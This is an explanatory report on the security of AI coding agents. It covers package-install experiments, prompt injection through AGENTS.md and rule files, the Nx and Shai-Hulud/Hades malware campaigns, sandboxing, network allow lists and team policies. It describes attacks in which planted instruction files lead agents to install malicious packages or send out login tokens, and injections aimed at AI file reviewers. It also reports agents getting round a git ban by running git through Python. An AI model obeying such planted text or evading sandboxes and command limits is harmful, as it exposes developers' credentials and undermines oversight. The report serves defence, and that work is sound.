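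Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack on names and sources. On identical projects, the same model caught the server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the server on the internet, Copilot CLI caught it in all 10 runs and Claude Code in none. A team therefore can't judge its risk from the model alone.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's first result to its pause for approval before a command runs. But they ran every agent non-interactively, with nobody there to approve commands, and the two programs also differ in their instructions and tools. The experiment shows that the program matters but does not establish why.

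The models could often identify what was wrong with a package they had just installed. In a follow-up test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local server in all ten runs, and each time it identified the problem when the user then asked for a quick security review. Opus installed every outdated package in the main experiment, but in Claude Code it named the security flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs. A warning after installation is too late for a malicious package, because its code has already run. An outdated package usually does no harm until the program uses the flawed part, so the developer still has time to replace it.

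### Security prompts and a check before installation

Warning the agent helped only with the danger the warning mentioned. The researchers gave three Codex models increasingly specific warnings about package sources. With no warning, the models never caught the server address hidden in the package list. A general reminder about security raised the detection rate to 33%, and the most specific warning raised it to 93%. None of these warnings helped the models catch the outdated version. When Bagmar and Saraf asked Sonnet to check versions against known flaws, its detection rate on one such package rose from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

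The benefit of the general reminder is doubtful. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the hidden server address in 9 of 30 runs without any warning, about as often as with the reminder. The gain from the specific warning is too large to explain this way.

The researchers also wrote a check that runs before an install command and can block it. It compares each package name with popular ones, looks up whether the package exists and how old it is, checks the source, and searches a database of known flaws. They judged that it covered 10 of the 11 attacks they had designed it for. It missed the package recommended by an error message, because that package was real and the check couldn't detect where the recommendation came from. The models had caught this attack every time, so the two defences complement each other.

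The check is a demonstration, and its score probably overstates how well it works. It examines only direct install commands in Python's `pip` tool, or the equivalent in `uv`, a newer package manager, so installing through another `uv` command avoids it. According to the paper's description, it would also miss an agent running a tampered build file, so it covers that attack only if the agent types the install command itself. But its checks on names and sources flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, so false alarms on popular packages should be rare.

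The source problem also appeared in JavaScript and Rust projects. Of the three models tested there, only Opus refused an untrusted server before its code ran, and only when the server was on the internet. Each attack was tested on one or a few examples in June 2026, and the products have changed since then. Claude Code's auto mode allows packages that the project's files already list, so it may allow packages from a tampered list.

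### Names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If models tend to invent the same name for different users, an attacker can register that name on a public index. The next agent that tries to install it gets the attacker's package without an error. Security companies call this slopsquatting. Unlike a registered misspelling, a name invented by a model may look nothing like the name of a popular package.

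In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues catalogued 205,000 package names that models predictably invent, according to Bagmar and Saraf. An attacker could choose from these names, but the count doesn't measure how often agents install them, because an agent that tries a missing package normally gets an error and can look for the right one.

Bagmar and Saraf ran a small, newer test of this, giving agents a project that used Celery, a Python library, without naming the package to install. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run. But Celery is well known and its package has the same name as the library, so the test is weak evidence about obscure libraries or ones whose package has a different name.

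Checking that a package exists would block an invented package name only until someone registers it. The researchers' tool also flags packages less than 30 days old, but an attacker can wait longer than that. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious npm campaign that, according to the security company Forever Security, went unnoticed for about two years.

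### Why prompt injection persists

The user's request and everything the agent reads reach the model as one sequence of text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A database avoids a similar problem by accepting a command and its data separately, so it never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

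The role labels on messages are part of the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow them but cannot guarantee it, because the model's next action still depends on the whole text, and a well-written passage in a file can change that action. Filters for suspicious wording can also fail, since an attacker can phrase a harmful request as a routine project requirement.

Perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either, because agents are supposed to follow some of the text they find. A README contains setup commands, and an AGENTS.md file exists to give the agent instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in a file would be much less useful. To follow only the legitimate ones, it would need to know whether the author had the right to give them, but a file looks the same whether a colleague wrote it or an attacker did using the colleague's stolen credentials.

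Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 314 attacks on Cursor and Copilot, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test system, AIShellJack, loaded a poisoned rule file into a project, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded which commands ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the setup. The versions tested date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

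Agents can probably still adapt to an unfamiliar machine, as they did in these tests, whereas conventional malware follows a fixed script and may fail. When an attack called for cloud credentials, one assistant began searching the whole disk, then switched to the home folder because the full search was inefficient. The attacker only had to supply the goal. Blocking the assistant's access to the terminal didn't remove the risk, because the assistant could still write harmful code into the project for the developer to run later.

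Success rates in newer tests vary widely, so a low rate on one set of attacks is weak evidence about others. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, fewer than 6% of attempts succeeded against Codex and almost none against Claude Code. Forever Security reported a success rate above 90% against Codex with a different attack. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions never worked against strong defences, but the same attack placed in documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

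### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's software stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how the file got there. According to Help Net Security, a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval, and operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but not before an agent reads a text file.

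This attack required the agent, because the file had no effect until someone started Codex in the Downloads folder. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, including those where the user has already worked. After following the file's instructions, Codex also changed settings that applied to all later sessions on the computer.

Forever Security's researchers wrote a different file to test Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In about half of their attempts, Claude Code sent the user's login token to a server they controlled, which let them take over the account. The company sells software that blocks such attacks and designed the Claude test itself, so these rates describe attacks that experts had chosen and refined. The file on the customer's machine is stronger evidence that criminals are trying this, but one case doesn't show how common it is.

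### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of software build tools installed about six million times a week. They had exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub to steal the token that let Nx publish to npm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, reports that the packages stayed online for four hours. Their install script searched for secrets, tried to use AI tools already on the machine, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories in the victims' accounts.

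The first phase exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz. Over 2,000 of the leaked secrets were unique and verified. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In a third phase, they used two compromised users' accounts to publish over 500 repositories from a single organisation.

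The AI tools added little to the attack. The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with permission prompts switched off, and asked for a list of files that might hold secrets. About half of the victims had at least one such tool. Some of the tools weren't logged in or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because of its default limit on which folders it could read. In many other cases, the tool searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

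Fewer than a quarter of the attempts stole any data through AI. In Wiz's sample, the resulting 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets. If that count is comparable with the 2,000 secrets leaked overall, AI accounted for less than 5% of them. The part of the script that didn't use AI had already taken the GitHub and npm tokens that made the later phases possible. The agents helped the attackers slightly at most. The attackers changed their request during the attack, and one version led to more refusals.

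A permission mode that required developers to approve every command by hand gave no protection against this attack, because the malware started its own session and chose the settings. Gemini's folder limit still worked in many of these sessions, which suggests that restrictions on what a tool can reach are harder for malware to switch off than approval prompts.

Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known they were affected, partly because the leaks were in employees' personal GitHub accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories containing them.

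### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in 2025, spreads from one victim to the next by itself. A poisoned package steals a developer's credentials, and the worm uses them to publish more poisoned packages or reach the company's cloud systems. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that the campaign grew in the first half of 2026. It reached Python's package index in April and May, and the attackers later took over maintainers' accounts and released malicious versions of hundreds of packages. The worm doesn't need a coding agent to spread, since any installation of a poisoned package can start the cycle.

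Some 2026 versions also used coding agents to stay on a machine or to spread. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes one that added a hook to Claude Code's project settings, so the credential-stealing code ran again each time someone opened the project.

Hades, the version that Fogel analysed in June 2026, could use one stolen GitHub token to add settings files for several coding tools to every repository the victim could change. Any developer who then opened one of those repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code could set off the malware without installing anything. Fogel reports that the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories. VS Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but a developer is likely to say yes to a project from their own company.

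Coding agents helped Hades but were not necessary, because VS Code could start the malware through an ordinary editor feature. In Claude Code and Gemini, the program ran the attacker's command directly. In Cursor, a rule file steered the model into running it, so that variant depended on prompt injection. Fogel's team examined the code without running it, and much of his account of the campaign comes from the security company StepSecurity and a developer whose repositories were affected.

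Hades also contained prompt injections aimed at the AI models that some security teams use to examine suspicious files. StepSecurity found text meant to make a model declare the file clean, and another company, Socket, found text likely to make a model refuse to examine it.

The malware could also delete the victim's home folder if someone revoked the stolen token, which complicates the usual advice to replace a leaked key immediately. Fogel recommends disconnecting the machine from the network and removing the malware before revoking the token.

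A campaign reported in October 2026 used similar methods. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that researchers at JFrog, a software company, found malicious code in 42 repositories with 11 legitimate owners. The code came from npm packages, and one of several ways it could start was through features of AI coding assistants that run commands automatically. The files were too large for GitHub's code search to index.

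In other cases, the agent or a related product served mainly as bait. Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) describes npm packages from February 2026 with names that imitated popular ones, including Claude Code's. Once installed, they also tampered with the victim's AI tools. On 29 October 2026, someone published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace that supplies Cursor and other editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it planted a login key and a tunnel that could give the attacker remote access. Cursor's makers estimate that the exposure lasted about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The attack used Claude Code as a disguise and did not involve a model.

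The October 2026 attack on Tensorlake did not involve an agent either, but Tensorlake's users run agents. Tensorlake provides isolated environments for AI-generated code, and the attackers released a malicious version of the package that developers install to use it. According to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the malware ran during installation, on the developer's own machine and outside Tensorlake's isolated environments. Researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after its publication.

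### Would a careful person have been safe?

One could object that these are ordinary supply-chain attacks, in which criminals tamper with software that other people trust, and that coding agents have merely appeared at the scene. For Nx, Tensorlake and the tampered extension, the objection is correct. The names and sources were the ones users expected, and someone who read the install command would have seen nothing unusual. Other attacks depended more on who was at the keyboard:

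| Attack | Effect on a careful person without an agent |
|---|---|
| A poisoned release of a trusted package | It works, because the command looks normal |
| A misspelled package name | It sometimes works, and the models tested catch most of these |
| An unfamiliar package server in a README | The person can notice the address before running the command |
| A server address deep in a package list | It probably works unless the person reads the whole file |
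| A hook in an agent's project settings | It fails, because no program reads the hook |
| A command that VS Code starts when a folder opens | It works if the person trusts the folder |
| Planted instructions in the Downloads folder | They fail unless the person opens the file and chooses to follow them |

Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, so the table's judgements about what a person would notice are estimates. People do fall for misspelled package names. A 2016 thesis by Tschacher, which Bagmar and Saraf cite, recorded 45,334 installations of lookalike packages in two weeks. An agent that corrects an obvious typo is safer in that respect than a tired programmer.

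The comparison with a careful person may also give people too much credit. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so many developers would probably approve an install from an unfamiliar server. Developers who let agents run installs without asking have no chance to notice the server first.

In the one direct comparison between people and agents that Bagmar and Saraf cite, Singla and colleagues studied 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The study covered pull requests, where a reviewer could still see the choice, and measured outdated packages rather than malicious ones.

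## Which technical limits work on the machine itself?

The most dependable limits are those the operating system enforces on every process an agent starts, mainly by restricting where the process can write files and which network addresses it can reach. These limits hold even when the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. But they have gaps, and most of them break some ordinary development work, which tempts people to turn them off.

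### Instructions, rules and enforced limits

Suppose a team doesn't want its agents to read `~/.ssh`, the folder that usually holds a developer's login keys. It could put that instruction in CLAUDE.md, add a deny rule that the agent's program checks before each tool call, let a classifier decide, or have the operating system block access to the folder.

An instruction in CLAUDE.md is only part of the text the model reads. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) reports that agents obey such instructions only some of the time, and often apologise when they don't.

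Deny rules and classifiers can block a command only before it runs. `npm test` looks harmless, but the tests it starts could read the folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, explains that once a command starts another program, the agent's program cannot see or control what the new program does. The operating system, by contrast, checks each attempt to open a file or network connection as it happens, whichever program makes it.

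*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests in which NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team routinely got past written instructions and models that judged commands. Such models tend to accept commands like `npm install` because development work depends on them. The post gives no success rates, and NVIDIA makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes the post recommends.

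The operating system can identify which process opens a file, but not why. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a fluid-flow program that can't be built without proprietary source files the agent must not see. The compiler runs under the same account as the agent and starts from the agent's shell, so a sandbox that hides the files from the agent also hides them from the compiler.

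### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's January guidance sorts nine controls into two groups. NVIDIA chose them mainly to stop prompt injection, but several would also contain accidents, such as an agent deleting the home folder.

| Control | Status | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved addresses | Mandatory | An attacker could otherwise take data or control the machine remotely |
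| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Startup files and programs planted elsewhere can run later, outside the sandbox |
| Block all writes to the agent's configuration files | Mandatory | Hooks and MCP settings often start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Other files reveal keys, source code and details of the machine |
| Run the whole editor, with its hooks and MCP servers, in the sandbox | Recommended | Many products sandbox only shell commands |
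| Use a virtual machine | Recommended | Containers and similar sandboxes share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system |
| Ask again each time an action would break a limit | Recommended | One legitimate approval could let a later attack through |
| Supply only the credentials a task needs | Recommended | An attacker who controls the agent can then use only those |
| Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old secrets and code build up in it |

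NVIDIA suggests letting the agent work freely inside the project folder, apart from configuration files. The agent could not access the most sensitive files outside the folder, even with the user's approval. A few necessary exceptions would be allowed in advance, and the agent would have to ask about everything else, so approval requests would be rarer and more likely to matter.

### File-system sandboxes

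A file-system sandbox starts a command with a list of folders it can use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and on Linux both Claude Code and Codex use a program called bubblewrap. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project and temporary folders. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code's is off until someone enables it.

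A sandbox would have stopped `rm -rf ~/` from emptying a home folder, and in the online-shop example it would have kept the agent from changing the terminal's startup file. It doesn't prevent the deletion of files inside the project, including uncommitted work and `.env` files. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials.

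Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. On native Windows, or if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting makes it exit instead.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry needs the user's approval in Manual mode and the classifier's approval in auto mode, but no approval in bypassPermissions mode. If an existing rule allows `curl` with any arguments, a `curl` retry runs without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off.

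Sandboxing breaks some developer tools. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, the test runner `jest` can hang, and `git push` over SSH fails on a Mac. Users can exclude these commands from the sandbox, but the commands then run with all of the user's access. People may also turn off a sandbox that interrupts their work too often, like the Codex user who enabled full access and then lost files.

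In return, the agent can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one. TrueFoundry, a software company, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to the network. Their requests go through a proxy, a relay program on the same machine, which checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed names. The list starts empty, and in Manual mode Claude Code asks the user about each new address. Codex turns network access off by default. OpenAI warns that turning it on allows connections to any address unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature.

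OpenAI (2026) uses these limits for its own developers. Its example settings let Codex reach the company's domains and Microsoft's login page, block the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar addresses.

A list of approved addresses could have stopped the uploads to a public file-sharing site in the Chaser Systems test. It would also help against the untrusted package servers that models often missed in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, because a proxy refuses an unapproved address even if the model notices nothing odd. By default, Claude Code's sandbox also blocks direct connections to servers on the developer's own machine, which would stop the attack that used a local package server.

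Data can still leave through an approved address. The Nx malware uploaded its victims' secrets to GitHub, a site most developers would have to allow. Claude Code's proxy relies on the destination name the program gives and doesn't normally look inside encrypted traffic. Network limits also don't affect what the agent sends to its model's provider.

The limits also break tools that ignore the proxy settings. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to an approved address.

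### The agent's own settings

A command that can edit an agent's settings can grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore denies writes to its own settings files and the project's git hooks, and no allow rule can override this. Codex makes the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. NVIDIA wants users to make such changes by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit.

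This protection doesn't help when the project already contains harmful settings, as in the Hades attack. NVIDIA lists malicious hooks and MCP startup commands among the risks that remain after a team applies the company's three mandatory controls.

The protection usually causes little trouble, but a `git merge` can fail when the other branch changes a protected file, and the developer then has to run it outside the sandbox. Codex also has to leave its default sandbox to make a commit, because a commit writes to `.git`.

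### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

Running the whole agent behind one boundary closes many of the gaps around shell commands. For example, the agent can have its own user account, which the operating system can keep out of the developer's home folder. On Windows, Codex's preferred sandbox creates two accounts, one for offline and one for online commands (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). An administrator has to set up the accounts once, and folders that every user can write to stay unprotected.

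Roy describes a second account that would hold the proprietary files, build the program when the agent asks, and send back a filtered reply. The compiler's messages may quote the protected code, but if the reply leaves them out and reports only success or failure, the agent can't use them to fix its errors. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the build instructions, because an agent that could edit them could make the build print the files.

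A container gives the agent its own file system and tools but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code can't escape through a flaw in a shared one. NVIDIA says the delay this adds is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, which wraps all of Claude Code instead of individual commands.

An agent in a container can still damage a project folder that it can write to. It also needs a login for its model, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside a container, including Codex's own credentials. In 2026, researchers found flaws in several products' approval dialogs and sandboxes. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* covers one of them.

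Terok, an open-source environment by Vyskočil and colleagues, combines several of these limits so that an agent can work without prompts. The researchers first assumed a container would be enough, then added three more safeguards:

- Each task runs in its own container, with a virtual machine as an experimental option.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections by default, and the user allows or refuses new addresses in a desktop notification.
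- The agent pushes its commits to a private copy of the repository, and the user decides which ones go on to GitHub.
- A vault outside the container adds the real credentials to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them.

Terok would keep a poisoned package away from the developer's files, and its separate repository would keep a bad push from reaching colleagues. The user still has to review the code before forwarding it, but in larger batches instead of command by command. The design treats the agent as untrusted but trusts the computer's kernel and the container software, so it does not cover escapes from the container. The paper does not test the design against attacks.

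### Credentials the agent can't read

Developers often store keys in environment variables, named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Any command the agent runs in that shell can print them. NVIDIA's red team also found tokens in `.env` files, shell histories and git repositories. It recommends never giving an agent a permanent secret, and using a short-lived token with limited permissions when a task needs a secret.

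Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later, whereas tokens that expired within an hour would have been useless by then.

An agent can also use a key without seeing it. Claude Code's masking feature gives sandboxed commands a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the real key for requests to approved addresses. Masking needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and it covers only the files and variables the user lists. On a Mac, it blocks listed files entirely. Claude Code's reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so the online shop would also need a rule that stops it from opening `.env`.

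An agent can still do damage with a key it cannot read, because its requests carry the key's full rights. With a masked administrator key, it could still delete a cloud database. Narrowing the key's rights limits the damage. For example, OpenAI gives the environments where its hosted agents run a key that can only connect environments, since code written by the agent can read the key.

Someone has to run the service that issues tokens and decide what each task may do. If the rights are too narrow or the token expires too soon, the agent's work stops partway.

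### Rules for installing packages

npm 12's block on install scripts would have stopped the Nx malware, which ran from an install script. The block doesn't cover code elsewhere in a package, and developers lose its protection if they routinely approve scripts, for example for packages that compile code.

**A private package registry** is a server, run by the company or a supplier, that holds the packages developers may install. NVIDIA's July post recommends allowing installs only from validated sources like this and blocking installs from arbitrary web addresses and git repositories. If the registry holds only approved packages, it also stops agents from installing packages whose names a model invented. A registry that automatically copies new releases from npm would copy malicious ones too. A strict registry needs staff to approve packages, and developers have to wait for approval. It also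 needs limits on network access, because a tampered project file can point the package manager to another server.

The package manager or registry can enforce a **waiting period**, refusing any version released less than, say, a week ago. The malicious Nx and Tensorlake versions came to light within hours, so even a one-day wait would probably have avoided both. A waiting period depends on someone else finding the problem in the meantime, so it would not have helped with the npm campaign that went unnoticed for about two years. It also delays urgent security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions.

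Neither NVIDIA post mentions install scripts or waiting periods, although the July post describes package installation as an easy way to run an attacker's code. A pre-installation check like the one Bagmar and Saraf tested could apply several of these rules at once.

### Adding a package under a network allow list

Suppose the agent working on the online shop decides it needs a package for formatting currencies. The agent runs in Claude Code's sandbox with npm 12, and the npm registry isn't yet on the list of approved addresses.

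1. The agent runs `npm install` with the package's name. The proxy finds that `registry.npmjs.org` isn't on the list, so the command waits.
2. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt about the address. "Yes" opens it for this session, and "don't ask again" opens it for later ones too. In auto mode, the agent names the address with the command, the classifier reviews both, and an approval lasts only for that command.
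3. npm downloads the package. If it also needs to write to a folder outside the project, such as its download cache, the developer has to add that folder to the sandbox's settings.
4. The package has an install script that would download a compiled program from a second address. npm blocks the script. If the developer approves it, it runs inside the sandbox, and the second address needs its own approval.
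5. The agent runs the tests, which load the new package. Its code can read most of the laptop, but it can write only to the permitted folders and connect only to approved addresses.

Administrators can also make the list strict. The install then fails in step 1 without a prompt, and the developer has to ask for the address to be added or use a private registry already on the list.

The prompt in step 2 shows an address but not a package. Approving npm's registry allows every package on it, including a misspelled or poisoned one, so an allow list doesn't replace the package rules. Developers also publish packages through the same registry, so malicious code that finds an npm token could use the open address to spread, as Shai-Hulud did. A developer who installs the package before starting the agent can keep the network closed, but has to know in advance what the agent will need.

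### Lists of commands

An allow list names commands the agent can run without asking for approval, while a deny list names commands it can't run at all. OpenAI's own rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect servers outside the sandbox without approval, because these commands only read data. NVIDIA thinks operating-system limits should make command lists unnecessary, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

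Blocking a command may not block the action, because an agent can sometimes do the same thing another way. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on `git` by calling it from a Python script. When a user enters auto mode, Anthropic suspends rules that allow any Python or Node command, because those commands would otherwise run without being checked by the classifier.

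Roy's case study shows how quickly a deny list can grow. He used Claude Code on the fluid-flow program and wanted to protect one folder and one file. Over four revisions in five weeks, the list grew from 14 rules naming 10 commands to 586 rules naming 145. The last revision added 30 rules for 15 commands that the list had already blocked for the folder but not for the file.

Roy also searched his session logs from the second week of June to the end of July 2026 and found 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and a rule against one part had blocked the whole line. One common example was a line that would delete an old build folder, then configure and compile the program. The rule against deletion also stopped the compilation.

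Of the 64 refusals, 28 came from rules that kept the agent within set boundaries, such as a single folder on a remote server, and 26 from rules against destructive commands. Only four involved a protected file or folder, and another five were deliberate tests of the limits. None blocked ordinary work on the protected files.

The study covers one user and one project, and Roy doesn't report how many commands ran without a refusal, so the counts can't give a refusal rate. They do suggest that the inconvenience comes from losing harmless commands. A refusal usually blocked several of these along with the forbidden one, and the agent then had to find another way to run them.

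### Moving the work to a cloud machine

An agent on a vendor's machine can't delete the developer's home folder or read the logins stored there. A poisoned package would run on a temporary machine with one project on it. For tasks that need only the repository, running the agent this way removes most of the risk to the laptop, and the developer doesn't have to configure a sandbox.

Teams still need to plan how agents get packages and credentials. The agent in Codex cloud works offline by default, so it can't install a package it finds it needs partway through a task. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a team can allow network access for chosen addresses and types of request. The list of addresses can start empty or with a ready-made set of common package sources.

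In Codex cloud, environment variables remain for the whole task but secrets do not, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The agent can therefore see a key saved as an ordinary variable. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environments*, suggests using secrets for private registry tokens, which the machine needs only during setup.

An agent in a cloud session still has some access to the developer's accounts. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the agent limited credentials for the repository, but the agent can use those to push code. Colleagues may then run that code on their own laptops. If the task needs a test database or a cloud account, someone has to give the agent access, and a mistaken command can then destroy the same data as it would from a laptop.

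Cloud machines also can't easily reach a database or device on the developer's desk, and they put the company's source code on the vendor's servers. Claude Code can run cloud sessions on an organisation's own infrastructure instead, but the organisation is then responsible for isolation, network limits and git credentials.

An agent used through a browser may still be running on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's Remote Control feature connects the company's web and mobile apps to a session on that machine. The agent then has the same access to the machine as it would from the terminal.

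## Can one policy cover every coding agent in a team?

One policy can cover every coding agent in a team if it describes what agents can do and puts each product's settings in an appendix that someone keeps up to date. Administrators have to enforce it separately in each product, and some products let users change settings that the company meant to lock.

### Why rules for single products go out of date

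A team could write separate rules for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but the three use different words for similar things:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user for approval | `default`, shown on screen as Manual | `untrusted` or `on-request` | Default Approvals |
| Stops asking | `bypassPermissions` | `never`, with a separate setting for the sandbox | Bypass Approvals or Autopilot |
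| Administrator's file | `managed-settings.json` | `requirements.toml` | `managed-settings.json`, in another folder |

A policy that tells developers to stay in default mode could mean either Manual mode or auto mode in Claude Code. Its settings files use the value `default` for Manual mode, but most sessions now start in auto mode.

A rule can also change meaning without anyone editing it. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's summary of release notes, the last step of Claude Code's move to auto mode took place on 28 September 2026. A company that allowed "the standard settings" on its Enterprise plan in August was therefore allowing something different by October. The same summary lists an October fix for a bug that let dangerous `rm` commands run without a prompt inside another shell command, so a policy also needs to specify a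 minimum version.

Paixão and colleagues studied five command-line agents and found that their built-in instructions or tool definitions changed about once a day, combined. Of the 1,911 stable releases, OpenCode had 930, about two a day, and Claude Code had 494, almost one a day. The researchers captured the first request from 1,886 releases and compared each release with the one before. The instructions or tool definitions had changed in 544 of 1,867 comparisons, or 29%.

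Most of these edits were small, but a few were very large. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool and cut the request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. The next version, released a day later, restored the definitions. Claude Code's instructions on writing comments in code changed five times.

Vendors rarely give safety as the reason for a change. The researchers traced the changes in the four open-source agents to 444 sets of commits with a stated reason, and only 13 of those mentioned safety or security. Of the 24 sets that edited instructions on permissions and risky operations, two mentioned either one. Developers may have had safety in mind without writing it down.

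The study covers the text the model receives, captured in an empty folder with standard settings. It doesn't measure changes in behaviour or in the program's own permission checks. It still gives teams good reason not to base a policy on an agent's built-in caution, since the vendor can rewrite the instructions behind it overnight.

### Agents that nobody approved

Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* reports BlueFlag's finding that 83% of organisations run coding agents nobody formally approved. BlueFlag sells software for governing such agents, and its November 2026 announcement doesn't give the number of organisations or how the company chose them. One unapproved agent on one laptop may be enough to put a company in the 83%, and a company with no approval process can't have approved any of its agents. The figure is therefore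 weak evidence of how many developers use unapproved tools.

No independent survey seems to have counted the same thing. Researchers have searched public repositories for traces of agents, but a commit doesn't show whether the author's employer allowed the tool.

A team can make its own count of the AI tools its developers use. Security software on laptops records which programs start, and BlueFlag uses data from two such products, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, to find AI tools on developer machines. The team can find others through settings files in repositories. The list should also include what each agent loads, since a hook or an MCP server can matter more than the agent's brand. Claude Code can report its plugins, hooks and MCP servers when a session starts, but only from machines where the company has already set up reporting, so these reports can't be used to find tools the company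 doesn't know about.

### Settings that users can't change

Managed settings are agent settings that an administrator fixes and the user can't change. Products also have managed defaults, which are easy to confuse with them. *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex keeps the two in separate files. Users can't override the requirements file, but they can change the defaults during a session. *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example of requirements that exclude both the `never` approval setting and full access without a sandbox.

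OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the same division in the company's own setup. Required settings limit Codex to its sandbox, while ordinary settings select Auto-review and add folders that Codex may write to. OpenAI's example makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so an agent working on one project could still damage another.

Setting Manual as the starting mode in Claude Code doesn't stop developers from switching to a less restrictive one. Anthropic notes that auto mode and bypassPermissions stay available when auto mode isn't an organisation's default. To rule them out, an administrator has to disable each one in managed settings. Administrators can also use managed settings to stop versions that are too old or too new from starting.

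Vendors' descriptions of their own controls don't always agree. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) said in July that a managed value for Copilot's reporting always overrides other settings, including environment variables. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* warns that environment variables can still override managed values in the Copilot Chat extension, and advises companies to remove conflicting ones from their machines. An administrator has to test such a setting by trying to override it as an ordinary user.

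### Whose name is on the action

When a developer starts Claude Code, its records identify the developer's account. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* says the program doesn't act under a separate service account in these sessions. The records show who is responsible, but outside services such as GitHub may still show only the developer, not the agent.

When companies reach Claude through a plain API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the records identify only the installation and the session, not the person, unless the administrator adds a name.

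Labels on commits can't replace a separate identity. Almost every Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured included an instruction to add a line naming Claude as co-author. OpenCode dropped a similar instruction in August 2025, and the first requests from Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code contained no such instruction. A search for co-author lines would miss much of what those agents commit.

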